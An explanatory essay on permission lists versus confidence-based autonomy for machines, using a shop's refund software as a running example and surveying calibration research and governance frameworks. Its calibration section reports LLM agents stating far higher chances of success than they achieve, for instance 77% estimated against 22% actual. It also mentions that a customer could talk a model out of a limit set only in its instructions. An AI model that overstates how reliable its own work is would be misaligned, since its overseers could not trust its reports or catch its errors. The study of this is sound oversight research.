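# Human-set permission lists and confidence-based autonomy: when a machine may act alone, and who answers for it

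## What are the two ways of deciding when a machine may act alone?

Organisations that give work to machines must settle which decisions a machine may make without a person's approval. One way is to write a permission list, which sets out in advance the tasks the machine may complete alone and the conditions that apply. The other is to set a confidence rule, under which the machine acts alone whenever its own estimate of its chance of being right reaches a set threshold. Engineers and managers use both methods, often together, in settings from factories to software agents. The choice affects accountability, because when a machine makes a bad decision, somebody has to explain why it was allowed to make that decision.

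Suppose a shop uses software to run its refund desk. The software reads a customer's receipt and reason, decides whether the shop owes the money, and can pay it straight to the customer's card. Under a permission list, the owner might let the software pay refunds of up to $50 alone and send everything larger to a clerk. Under a confidence rule, the software pays a refund of any size if it estimates at least a 95% chance that it is right, and sends the rest to the clerk. Handing a case to a person instead of acting on it is called escalation, and the two rules escalate different cases. A $30 claim with a torn receipt stays with the software under the list, but goes to the clerk under the confidence rule if the damage leaves the software less than 95% sure. A claim for a $900 television with a perfect receipt goes to the clerk under the list, but the software can handle it alone under the confidence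 rule.

### Decision rights, capability and accountability

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision and have it carried out. Authority is broader and means a person's standing to direct an organisation's affairs and delegate some of that power. The shop's owner has authority over the till, so she can give a clerk or a program the decision right over small refunds.

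Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. Software with a login to the shop's payment system may be able to send out $5,000 even if the decision right the owner gave it covers only $50. A decision right can also exceed capability, as when a new clerk has the right to settle large claims before he has learned to spot a forged receipt.

Management researchers have begun to describe the division of work between people and AI as an allocation of decision rights. In *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024) use the term "cognitive reapportionment" for designing an organisation's decision processes so that authority is divided among people, systems and combinations of them in the way that best uses their cognitive resources. They suggest sorting decisions by type. Pricing, traffic routing and stock control are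 routine enough to delegate, while people still typically decide on hiring, new products and corporate strategy. A permission list is based on the same kind of sorting, though Konsynski and colleagues expect the line between the two groups to blur as systems improve. Their stated aim is to use cognitive resources efficiently, and an allocation could achieve that while leaving it unclear who answers for a mistake.

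Responsibility and accountability are harder to separate. Bovens (2007) points out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that French, German, Dutch and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of the English pair. Here, responsibility means the duty to see that a task goes properly. The clerk is responsible for the claims that reach him, and the owner for the desk as a whole. Accountability means the responsible person must also answer to someone else.

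Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions, and he wanted a definition narrow enough to test whether a given official or agency of the European Union was accountable.

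Each part of that definition excludes something. Suppose the refund software pays $900 to a fraudster. If the shop only publishes a log of its refunds, Bovens would call that transparency rather than accountability, because no specific forum has to scrutinize the log. An apologetic letter that the manager chooses to send customers doesn't count either, because she was not obliged to write it. Accountability begins when she has to explain the payment to a forum such as the chain's auditor, who can question her about why the software was able to pay out that much and judge her answer inadequate. The auditor need not have the power to punish. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot impose a penalty but still obtains redress. The forum also need not be the actor's superior; a court, for example, is a forum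 for people it does not employ.

Under Bovens's definition, an actor gives an account after the fact, although he adds that accountability also works by prevention and anticipation. The actor must be an individual or an organisation, so refund software cannot be the accountable party, however much of the work it does. When a shop transfers a decision right to a program, the people who made the transfer, or the organisation they work for, must still answer for the program's decisions.

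### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

Researchers were dividing work between people and machines long before anyone wrote about decision rights. The usual starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report that ten American psychologists wrote for the Air Navigation Development Board. One part is headed "Division of Responsibility Between Men and Machines", where "responsibility" means a share of the work and doesn't imply that a machine would have to justify itself to anyone.

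That report contained what engineers now call the Fitts list, eleven statements about whether people or machines perform a given function better. According to a later summary in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014), machines are faster, more consistent and better at deduction, while people reason inductively, correct their errors well and cope better with variation. Read literally, the list implies a simple policy of giving each function to whichever does it better.

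The policy is based entirely on capability. At the refund desk, the software may well match receipts to sales records faster than any clerk, and the clerk may be better at noticing that a returned coat has been worn. Neither ability gives anyone the right to pay out the shop's money. Comparisons of ability also go out of date. The psychologists of 1951 warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later be built to do. A division of work based on relative ability has to change each time the machines improve, and somebody has to decide when.

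The Fitts list has had many critics. Cummings reports the complaint that it encourages engineers to look for points where a machine can replace a person. But De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found that researchers were still citing it sixty years later. They defended it as a scientific theory that explains which functions people end up automating, not as a guide to engineering decisions. That defence is reasonable, but a theory of what people tend to automate is not a rule for what a machine may do in a given situation.

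In 1978 the question changed from whether a person or a machine should do a task to how much of it the machine should do. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and manipulators, which a person on the surface could steer directly or leave partly to a computer. Its scale of automation has ten levels. In Cummings's reproduction of the scale, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 2 it presents a complete set of options, at 3 it narrows them to a few, and at 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and must then inform the person, at 8 it acts and informs the person only if asked, and at 9 it acts and informs the person only if it decides to. At level 10 it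 decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a single level for the whole task would not show how the stages differ. For example, refund software might fetch the sales record and check it against the returns policy without human involvement, then propose a decision and wait for a clerk's approval before paying.

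These scales do address one aspect of authority, since Cummings observes that the ten levels are largely about who makes the final decision in a case. But they don't specify how a case is assigned its level. At the refund desk, under the $50 list, the software pays a $30 claim and then reports it (level 7), but waits for the clerk on a $300 claim (level 5). Under the 95% rule, a claim that the software rates at 98% is also handled at level 7, and one that it rates at 60% is handled at level 5. An observer who recorded only each case's level couldn't tell whether the owner had set it in advance or the software had set it on the spot from its own estimate.

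Parasuraman and colleagues presented their model to designers as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A designer could follow this advice carefully and still write either of the two refund rules.

### The two rules stated exactly

Let *x* be a single case, such as one customer's claim, and let *k*(*x*) be the type of task it involves. The permission list contains a set *L* of task types and attaches conditions *C*(*x*) to the type *k*(*x*). The system estimates the probability *p*(*x*) that its chosen action is right, and *τ* is the threshold.

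- Permission list: the system may act alone on *x* if and only if *k*(*x*) is in *L* and *C*(*x*) holds.
- Confidence rule: the system may act alone on *x* if and only if *p*(*x*) ≥ *τ*.

At the refund desk, *L* contains only "pay a refund", and *C*(*x*) is the condition that the amount is $50 or less. For the confidence rule, *τ* is 0.95, which the owner could derive by weighing the cost of a wrong refund against the cost of a clerk's time. She also has to define "right", perhaps as what an experienced clerk with all the facts would have done, because *p*(*x*) doesn't estimate anything without such a standard.

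The two rules limit different things. The list caps the loss from any one mistake at $50 but doesn't cap the number of mistakes, so a thousand wrong payments of $50 would cost the shop $50,000. The software also still has to decide whether each small refund is justified, and it may do so badly. The confidence rule limits how often the software errs when it acts alone. If its estimates are accurate, no more than about 5% of the refunds it pays without a clerk should be wrong, but the rule doesn't limit the size of those refunds, which could be for phone cases or televisions.

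### Why the contrast is one of degree

A person sets the limits under both the permission list and the confidence rule. For the confidence rule, that person chooses the threshold, and can raise it to 99% or switch the arrangement off. The confidence rule can even be written as a permission list with a single entry: the software may pay any refund if *p*(*x*) is at least 0.95.

A permission list depends on the machine's perception, because its conditions refer to facts about the world and the system can act only on its reading of those facts. For "$50 or less" this hardly matters, because the amount is already a number in the sales record. But the owner might add that the item must be unopened, which the software judges from a photograph. The image model returns a probability that the box is sealed, and someone has to choose the probability at which the software treats the condition as met.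 The permission list then contains a confidence threshold, and if a neatly resealed box meets it, the software will make a payment that the owner never meant to allow.

Cummings makes the same point about automation in general. She writes that a computer will carry out a procedure more consistently than any person, but only if it has selected the correct one, which depends heavily on sensing. Sensors degrade and fail, and her example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice caused its airspeed measurement system to give the pilots erroneous information. In operation, even a carefully written rule is no more reliable than the instruments used to check whether its conditions hold.

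The two methods still differ in what a person can say beforehand. Before the desk opens, the owner with a $50 list can tell her auditor which kinds of refund the software will decide, even if she knows nothing about how it works. The owner with a 95% rule can tell the auditor the threshold, but she has to run the model to find out which refunds will meet it.

The shop owner could run the confidence rule on last year's claims, and might learn that it would have handled most clothing returns alone and almost no electronics. That weakens the objection that she can't know what the software will handle alone under such a rule. But this forecast holds only while the model and the customers stay roughly the same. If the supplier retrains the model, the software may start paying television claims the following week, even though nobody at the shop has changed the 95% threshold. Under the $50 list,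 the clerk handles television claims until someone edits the list.

Real arrangements fall at many points between these two. If an owner lets the software settle "routine refunds", the permission looks like an item on a list, but the model still has to decide which refunds are routine. If a shop sells only phone cases and lets the software handle returns when it is at least 95% confident, an auditor can know in advance almost as much about what the software will do alone as they could from a proper list.

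## How does confidence decide when a system acts alone, and how far can it be trusted?

The owner of the refund desk picked 95% as her threshold, but she could have calculated one. The engineer C. K. Chow set out the usual method in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern recognition systems. Such a system could classify an item or "reject" it, meaning decline to classify it. Chow's rule gives the confidence level below which rejecting an item does less harm than risking an error.

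### Calculating the threshold

Suppose a clerk's review costs *r* and always catches a mistake, while a mistake that nobody catches costs *e*. If the software has probability *p* of being right about a claim, letting it act alone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*e*. Sending the claim to the clerk costs *r* in every case. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*e* < *r*, which rearranges to

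*p* > 1 − *r*/*e*.

For a large refund, let a review cost $5 and a wrong payment cost $500. The threshold is 1 − 5/500, or 99%.

An inaccurate confidence estimate does harm only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, since the system acts in both cases.

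That can be expensive. Say the software reports 99.5% confidence on a batch of $500 claims but is right on only 97% of them. By its own figures, acting alone has an expected loss of $2.50 a claim, compared with $5 for the clerk to review it, so it pays them all. The real expected loss is 3% of $500, or $15 a claim. Over a thousand claims, the shop loses $10,000 more than it would have spent on reviewing them all. The software applied the correct threshold, but its confidence figure was 2.5 points too high.

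By the same formula, a flat 95% threshold is too strict for phone cases and too lax for televisions. If a wrong refund costs the shop the amount refunded, 95% is right for a $100 claim, but a $30 claim needs only about 83% and a $900 television needs 99.4%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that varies from case to case, which would let the owner set a threshold for each claim from its price. At $5 or below, the threshold is zero because a review costs $5, at least as much as the refund. The software then pays whatever its confidence, much as if a permission list allowed those refunds.

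Chow assumed that the system knew the true probabilities. In real problems these are usually unknown, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes, so engineers must use estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of item.

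### Selective prediction, learning to defer and conformal prediction

Selective prediction avoids some of this difficulty because it needs only a ranking of cases by confidence. The owner takes 1,000 old claims whose right answers she knows and sorts them by the software's confidence, highest first. Suppose the software got 6 of the top 600 wrong, 20 of the next 250 and 45 of the last 150. If it handles only the top 600, its coverage (the share of cases it decides alone) is 60%, and its error rate on them is 1%. The error rate rises to about 3% if it handles the top 850 and to 7.1% if it handles all 1,000. Engineers plot coverage against error rate as a risk–coverage curve, and the owner chooses a point on it.

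She can do this even if the software's "99%" isn't accurate as a probability, as long as higher numbers go with fewer mistakes. The standard measure of that ordering is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is separate from the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence. Under a confidence rule, such a model would handle every case alone or escalate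 every case, depending on the threshold.

Chow's rule as stated above and the risk–coverage curve leave out the reviewer's mistakes, but learning to defer includes them. If *q* is the chance that the clerk gets a claim wrong, a review costs *r* + *qe*, and the software should act alone when *p* > 1 − *q* − *r*/*e*. If the clerk gets one $500 claim in fifty wrong, a review costs $15 on average, the same as the overconfident software was costing. The threshold then drops from 99% to 97%.

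Engineers train the system on the clerk's past decisions as well as the right answers, so that it can estimate where it and the clerk each tend to fail. It might decide a claim with a blurred receipt itself, because the clerk would also misread the receipt, and hand over a claim for a worn coat, because the clerk would spot the wear. This training requires a record of the clerk's decisions on claims whose right answers someone later established. The estimates describe the clerks who made those decisions, so they go out of date when the staff change.

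Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. For a desk that can answer only "pay" or "refuse", it works as follows.

1. The owner sets aside 999 past claims with known answers that the model did not see in training. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly.
2. She chooses an error rate, say 5%, and sorts the scores. The 950th smallest becomes the cutoff. (The general formula takes position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for *n* claims and error rate α.)
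3. For a new claim, the software scores "pay" and "refuse" in the same way and keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.
4. If one answer remains, the software acts on it. If both remain, or neither, the claim goes to the clerk.

The set of remaining answers will contain the right one at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the model is. A bad model produces more sets with two answers, and so more work for the clerk. The proof assumes that the old and new claims are exchangeable, meaning any ordering of them was equally likely. If a new fraud scheme or a change in the shop's stock breaks that assumption, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method gives no warning.

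The guarantee also covers all claims together, but the owner cares most about the ones the software decides alone. A set that contains both "pay" and "refuse" always includes the right answer, so every miss falls on the other claims. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims leave one answer and 400 leave both. A 5% guarantee allows 50 misses, and all 50 could be among the 600, an error rate of 8.3% on the claims the software decides alone.

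### Chernova and Veloso's robot driver

Roboticists have used confidence to decide when a machine should stop and request help. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014, first published in 2009), Chernova and Veloso trained a simulated car to drive on a busy highway by copying a human teacher. The car travelled at 60 mph among slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. At each decision it either acted or paused to request a demonstration, which became new training data.

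Chernova and Veloso's system had to pass two tests before acting alone. Its confidence in the chosen action had to exceed a threshold, and the situation had to be close enough to one the teacher had already demonstrated. They added the distance test because confidence can be high in situations the system has no experience of. If the training examples form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers assign their highest confidence to the middle of the ring, which is farthest from any example.

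With one hand-picked confidence threshold, the car stopped asking for help after 1,008 demonstrations but still spent 3.8% of its time in contact with other cars. Using separate thresholds for different parts of the problem, each calculated from the car's confidence in its past mistakes, halved these to 504 demonstrations and 1.9%. This fits the earlier finding in favour of several thresholds. In both versions, however, the car became confident enough to stop asking for help while it was still hitting other cars.

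The collisions ended only when the teacher also watched the car drive and corrected its mistakes afterwards. The full method, which combined the car's requests with the teacher's corrections, took 703 demonstrations and produced no collisions in the test. Corrections alone also produced none, with 547 demonstrations, so the teacher's watching seems to have mattered more for safety than the car's requests. Chernova and Veloso also relied on stopping the simulation whenever the car needed help, which isn't possible with a real car travelling at 60 mph.

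### Measurements of calibration since 2025

A developer can gauge a language model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to words or by asking it for a percentage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that the two are not interchangeable, because either can be well calibrated when the other is not. Most recent studies of agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, use the stated percentage.

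Psychologists documented overconfidence in people in the 1970s, and machine learning researchers had documented it in neural networks by 2017. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions in a preregistered study. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

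Like people, the models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern that doesn't show in the average. In one test they had to guess a person's age at death, given the person's sex and an age already reached. On the hardest version, which asked for a guess within one year, they stated 34.2% confidence when the true chance was 9.6%. Under a confidence rule, mistakes on hard cases therefore get through, while the clerk reviews easy cases that needed no review. The five models built for step-by-step reasoning did much better on that test than the six others. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similarly confident answers, was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

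The gap between confidence and accuracy has been larger on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks to test agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent using the same model then inspected the finished code for each task and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Estimated success | Actual success |
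|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely distinguished working code from broken code, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. If some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, the measured success rates are too low and the gap is smaller than it looks. But closing a gap of 34 points or more would take a great many faulty tests.

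Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found overconfidence in every model they tested, although most predicted their successes better than chance. In several leading models the overconfidence grew worse as a task went on. When failure was costly, the models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but turned out badly because those estimates were too high, much as with the $500 refunds.

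A confidence threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success at computer tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two benchmarks, while Qwen3.5-9B, small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated its own by 38 and 41. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

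How far confidence can be trusted also depends on when it is measured. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, recorded the confidence of five models at every step of long web-research questions. At the end, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tried averaged above 0.60. They attribute this largely to agents switching from one line of search to another, which happened in 87% of runs on one benchmark, so early confidence often concerned a search the agent later dropped. They recommend waiting for the final confidence and restarting if it is low. That works for research, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computing, but restarting would not recover a payment the agent had already sent.

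Some of the worst results for confidence ratings come from unfamiliar problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list unsolved geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then set it to work on them. For the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. It failed on the only conjecture it rated at 90% or more. Open research problems are an extreme test, and these results are weak evidence about the model's confidence in reading a receipt. More ordinary changes in the input can also make confidence less reliable. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites earlier evidence that a model's assessment of itself gets worse when its inputs differ from its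 training data.

A model can even be more confident when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge which passage a teenager had written. In five of them, confidence either had no relation to being right or was higher on wrong answers. For Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, sending low-confidence answers to a person would have picked the wrong cases for human review. This was a small case study built around a deliberately misleading item, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are.

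### Sorting easy cases from hard ones

Despite these gaps, a confidence rule can separate easy cases from hard ones within a single type of task, as it did with the torn receipt. For a permission list to do the same, the owner would have to anticipate torn receipts, faded ink, foreign currencies and every other source of trouble, and write a condition for each. A confidence estimate can respond to combinations of problems that nobody listed.

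The conjectures are good evidence that a model's confidence can help rank problems even when its probabilities are very inaccurate. Khaitan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.714 on these 87 problems. The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time to check only a few attempts should therefore start with those 17, but should not trust any individual rating.

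Recalibration is meant to turn a useful ranking into usable probabilities. A developer compares past confidence with past results and fits a correction, so that a reported 99.5% becomes 97% if the system was right in 97% of such cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recalibrating an agent's stated confidence before treating it as a probability. In the programming study, a simple correction cut GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

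The correction is only a partial fix because it doesn't change how the cases are ranked. GPT-5.2 Codex's AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected probabilities for its code would mostly be near its 35% success rate. With a 99% threshold, the corrected rule would escalate almost everything. This is much safer than the uncorrected rule, but it leaves the software almost nothing to do alone.

Training can improve the ordering as well. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model for stating confidence that matched the outcome of a whole task. In a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The trained agent became better at predicting from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had more difficulty distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which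 is closer to what the refund desk needs when two similar claims arrive. Hathidara ran each version of this live training only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Any correction also needs fresh results, which a confidence rule tends to hide. The clerk sees the claims that the software escalates, but nobody checks the ones it pays alone, where overconfidence does its harm. The owner can fix this by having the clerk review a random sample of those payments. If the software reports 99.5% confidence on 200 of them, she should expect one mistake, but she would find about six if the true accuracy were 97%. At $5 a review, the check costs $1,000, a tenth of the extra loss on a thousand such claims. A sample of 20 would probably contain no mistakes at either accuracy, so she would learn almost nothing from it. Checking whether a system meets a higher threshold takes more cases.

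### Permission and overload

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score doesn't show whether the system is allowed to act. The software may be 99.9% confident that a customer is owed $900, and the clerk may agree, but if the owner never gave it the decision right over refunds of that size, it still may not issue the refund. The owner could redefine a correct refund as one that is both owed and permitted, but the software would then have to estimate the limits of its own authority, and could get them wrong, when the owner could have specified them.

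*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) proposes separate checks on these things. A system may act only if its confidence is high enough, the possible harm is small enough and its sources have the legal or institutional standing the task requires. In a simulation where both rules automated about 44% of cases, this rule made 2.5 high-impact errors per thousand decisions, compared with 11.9 for a rule based on the model's confidence alone. But Sarker wrote the formula that generated the errors and made them more likely when sources were weak, so a rule that checked sources was bound to do better. The simulation also isn't backed by field data. His reason for separating the checks doesn't depend on the simulation, though, since a threshold can account for the harm a mistake would do without showing who had the right to risk it.

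The other weakness is that the software can escalate more cases than people can review. Suppose the desk gets 1,000 claims a day, the software escalates 100 and the clerks can review 120. One morning a supplier changes the layout of its receipts, and confidence falls below the threshold on 600 claims. The software is following its rule, but by evening 480 customers are still waiting. A permission list also produces a queue when large claims surge, but the owner can forecast that from sales. Confidence can fall on many unrelated claims at once because one model reads them all. Driverless car fleets that rely on remote staff for help, as Waymo's does, are open to the same kind of surge.

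Applying Chow's formula mechanically makes the problem worse. The formula treats the cost of a review as fixed, but a review costs more when customers have to wait for it. If the backlog raises that cost from $5 to $25, the confidence threshold for a $500 refund falls from 99% to 95%. The software would then pay more large claims without review on the day it had the most trouble reading receipts.

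## How is a permission list written, enforced and changed?

"Pay refunds of $50 or less" is too short to work as a permission list. The shop's owner must also decide how many refunds the software may pay in a day, what will block it from paying more, and who will answer for its mistakes. To settle these points, she has to break the desk's work into tasks and write an entry for each one she wants the software to do alone.

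### Writing an entry

Everyday descriptions of work are usually too loose for a permission list. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of "notify the customer", which could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or requesting approval for it. Armesto and Kolb define an action by what is done, to what, with what content, by whom, with which tool and when, because the same words may be acceptable as a draft but forbidden as a sent message. At the refund desk, "handle refunds" splits into reading the claim, looking up the sale, proposing a decision, paying the card, writing to the customer and returning the item to stock.

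The owner then rates each task on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the shop could undo it and how easily someone could check it. Looking up a sale rates well on all three, but paying a card rates badly on the second because a fraudster won't send the money back. She can improve that rating by holding payments until closing time, which gives the clerk a few hours to cancel one.

These ratings are separate from people's comfort with automation. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) surveyed people about 100 tasks and found no overall preference for fully automating any of them. Willingness to delegate correlated most closely with trust in the machine. Those opinions are now old, and the owner couldn't learn even from current ones whether she could recover a payment.

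Next come the conditions and limits, including running totals, since the $50 cap applies only to each claim. Where possible, the owner chooses conditions that the shop's records can settle without an image model. The software may not do anything that the list omits. A complete entry might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Pay a refund to the card used for the purchase |
| Conditions | The receipt number matches a sale in the past 30 days, and the shop has not already refunded the item |
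| Limit per claim | $50 |
| Running totals | $100 per customer in any 30 days; $1,500 a day for the whole desk |
| Escalation | Send the clerk any claim that fails a condition or would exceed a limit |
| Enforcement | The payment service checks every condition and limit against the shop's own records and blocks any payment that fails |
| Record | Keep the claim, the amount and the result of each check for one year |
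| Checking | Each week the clerk re-examines one payment in five, chosen at random |
| Owner | Dana Reyes, shop manager |
| Suspension | Any member of staff may stop payments at once |
| Review | March 1, or earlier if the supplier changes the model; the permission lapses unless Reyes renews it |

With this entry, the shop can lose at most $10,500 between weekly checks, however badly the software judges claims. That maximum depends on the enforcement line, which has the payment service apply the $50 limit. If the limit appeared only in the model's instructions, the shop would be relying on the model to follow it every time, and a persuasive customer might talk it into an exception. The payment service is an ordinary program that doesn't read the customer's message. It needs its own access to the sales records, however, because a model that misreads a receipt could otherwise give it false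 figures and get a wrong payment approved.

Reyes's name is there because a department can't be questioned the way a person can. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, requires a named human owner for every AI output, however independently the AI works. Bara argues that if accountability ends with a "process", nobody has enough incentive to keep checking. The owner doesn't have to examine each output but must accept accountability for it.

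### Permission below capability

An organisation may also let a system do less than it is capable of because of how the task is rated. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, describes a scheme that rates each AI system on two five-level scales, one for capability and one for allowed autonomy.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
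|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning | Performs one task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Advises, while a person acts |
| 3 | Plans and completes a task that a person defines | Carries out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plans open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Runs and adapts a whole operation | Runs an operation under policies that people authorised beforehand |

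Reviewers assess capability first, and the result sets the highest autonomy level they may consider. A system at capability level C4 can't go above autonomy level A4. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and settle on a lower autonomy level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the system before using it.

One of the company's systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When a user tells it to "find and fix data gaps", it locates the gaps, reads the job logs to find the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate each of its component agents at C3, but the combined system at C4 because it plans across these steps. The company runs it at A3 because a bad repair job can corrupt other data that depends on the same source. A person monitors the results, approves consequential repairs and can reverse them.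 The software also passes the user's identity to each tool, limits how often an agent can repeat a step and keeps a log that cannot be altered.

A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil and gas field reports a year. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, so it only gives advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source of truth, and a crew that installs the wrong size of equipment down a well can't undo the mistake.

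The difference between the two systems supports rating reversibility and ease of checking separately from skill. Reversibility is a limited safeguard because people have to notice a mistake before they can reverse it. Zheng and colleagues call the data repairs reversible, but warn that a bad one can degrade data silently. They also leave the central question, whether a risk is acceptable, to each company's existing risk process. They report no error rates for either system, so these cases illustrate how ExxonMobil makes the decision but don't show that it prevents harm.

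### Raising autonomy on evidence

An organisation that starts cautiously needs a way to decide when to allow the AI to do more. Bara's framework bases this decision on four ratings: how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on that specific type of task. The last rating can be unproven, emerging, established or mature.

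The ratings determine which of four tiers applies. At Tier 1, a person does the work with the AI's help. At Tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it. At Tier 3, a person checks only a sample, and Bara suggests starting at 20%. At Tier 4, the AI works independently within set limits and is audited periodically.

| Definition / ease of checking / record | Minor error | Moderate error | Serious error |
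|---|---|---|---|
| High / high / mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High / high / established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High / medium / established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium / medium / established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium / medium / emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low definition or low ease of checking | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven record | Tier 1 pilot | Tier 1 pilot | No AI |

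A small refund is well defined and moderately easy to check, and a mistake costs little. Once the software has an established record on small refunds, the task reaches Tier 3, which matches the one-in-five check in the shop's entry. New software can't start at that tier, however well it does on other tasks, because its record on a task can improve only through results at lower tiers.

Bara recommends at least three work cycles before a move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and another eight before Tier 4. With two-week cycles, moving from Tier 1 to Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. During each period, errors must stay below a set rate and none can be critical. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, after two cycles in a row with too many errors, or when the team has too few people to do the checking. Any team member can trigger it without approval. Bara made promotion slow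 and demotion quick to counter the pressure on teams to delegate too much.

This is still a permission list, although its contents change with evidence. People check past results for a type of task and then decide whether to change its tier, so the tier doesn't depend on the software's confidence in today's claim. Under the matrix, tasks where an error would be serious can never rise above Tier 2, where a person reviews everything, even with a perfect record.

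The matrix has no row for a well-defined, easily checked task with an emerging record, though such a task must pass through that stage between unproven and established. Counting cycles is also a crude measure of evidence, since three cycles with ten refunds each give only 30 results. Bara describes the numbers as reasoned estimates and has not tested the framework in the field.

### Approving rules instead of acts

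Above Tier 2, nobody approves individual acts beforehand. Armesto and Kolb argue that institutions can still keep control, because they already delegate by ratifying rules. They call the set of actions an institution has authorised in advance a "delegation envelope".

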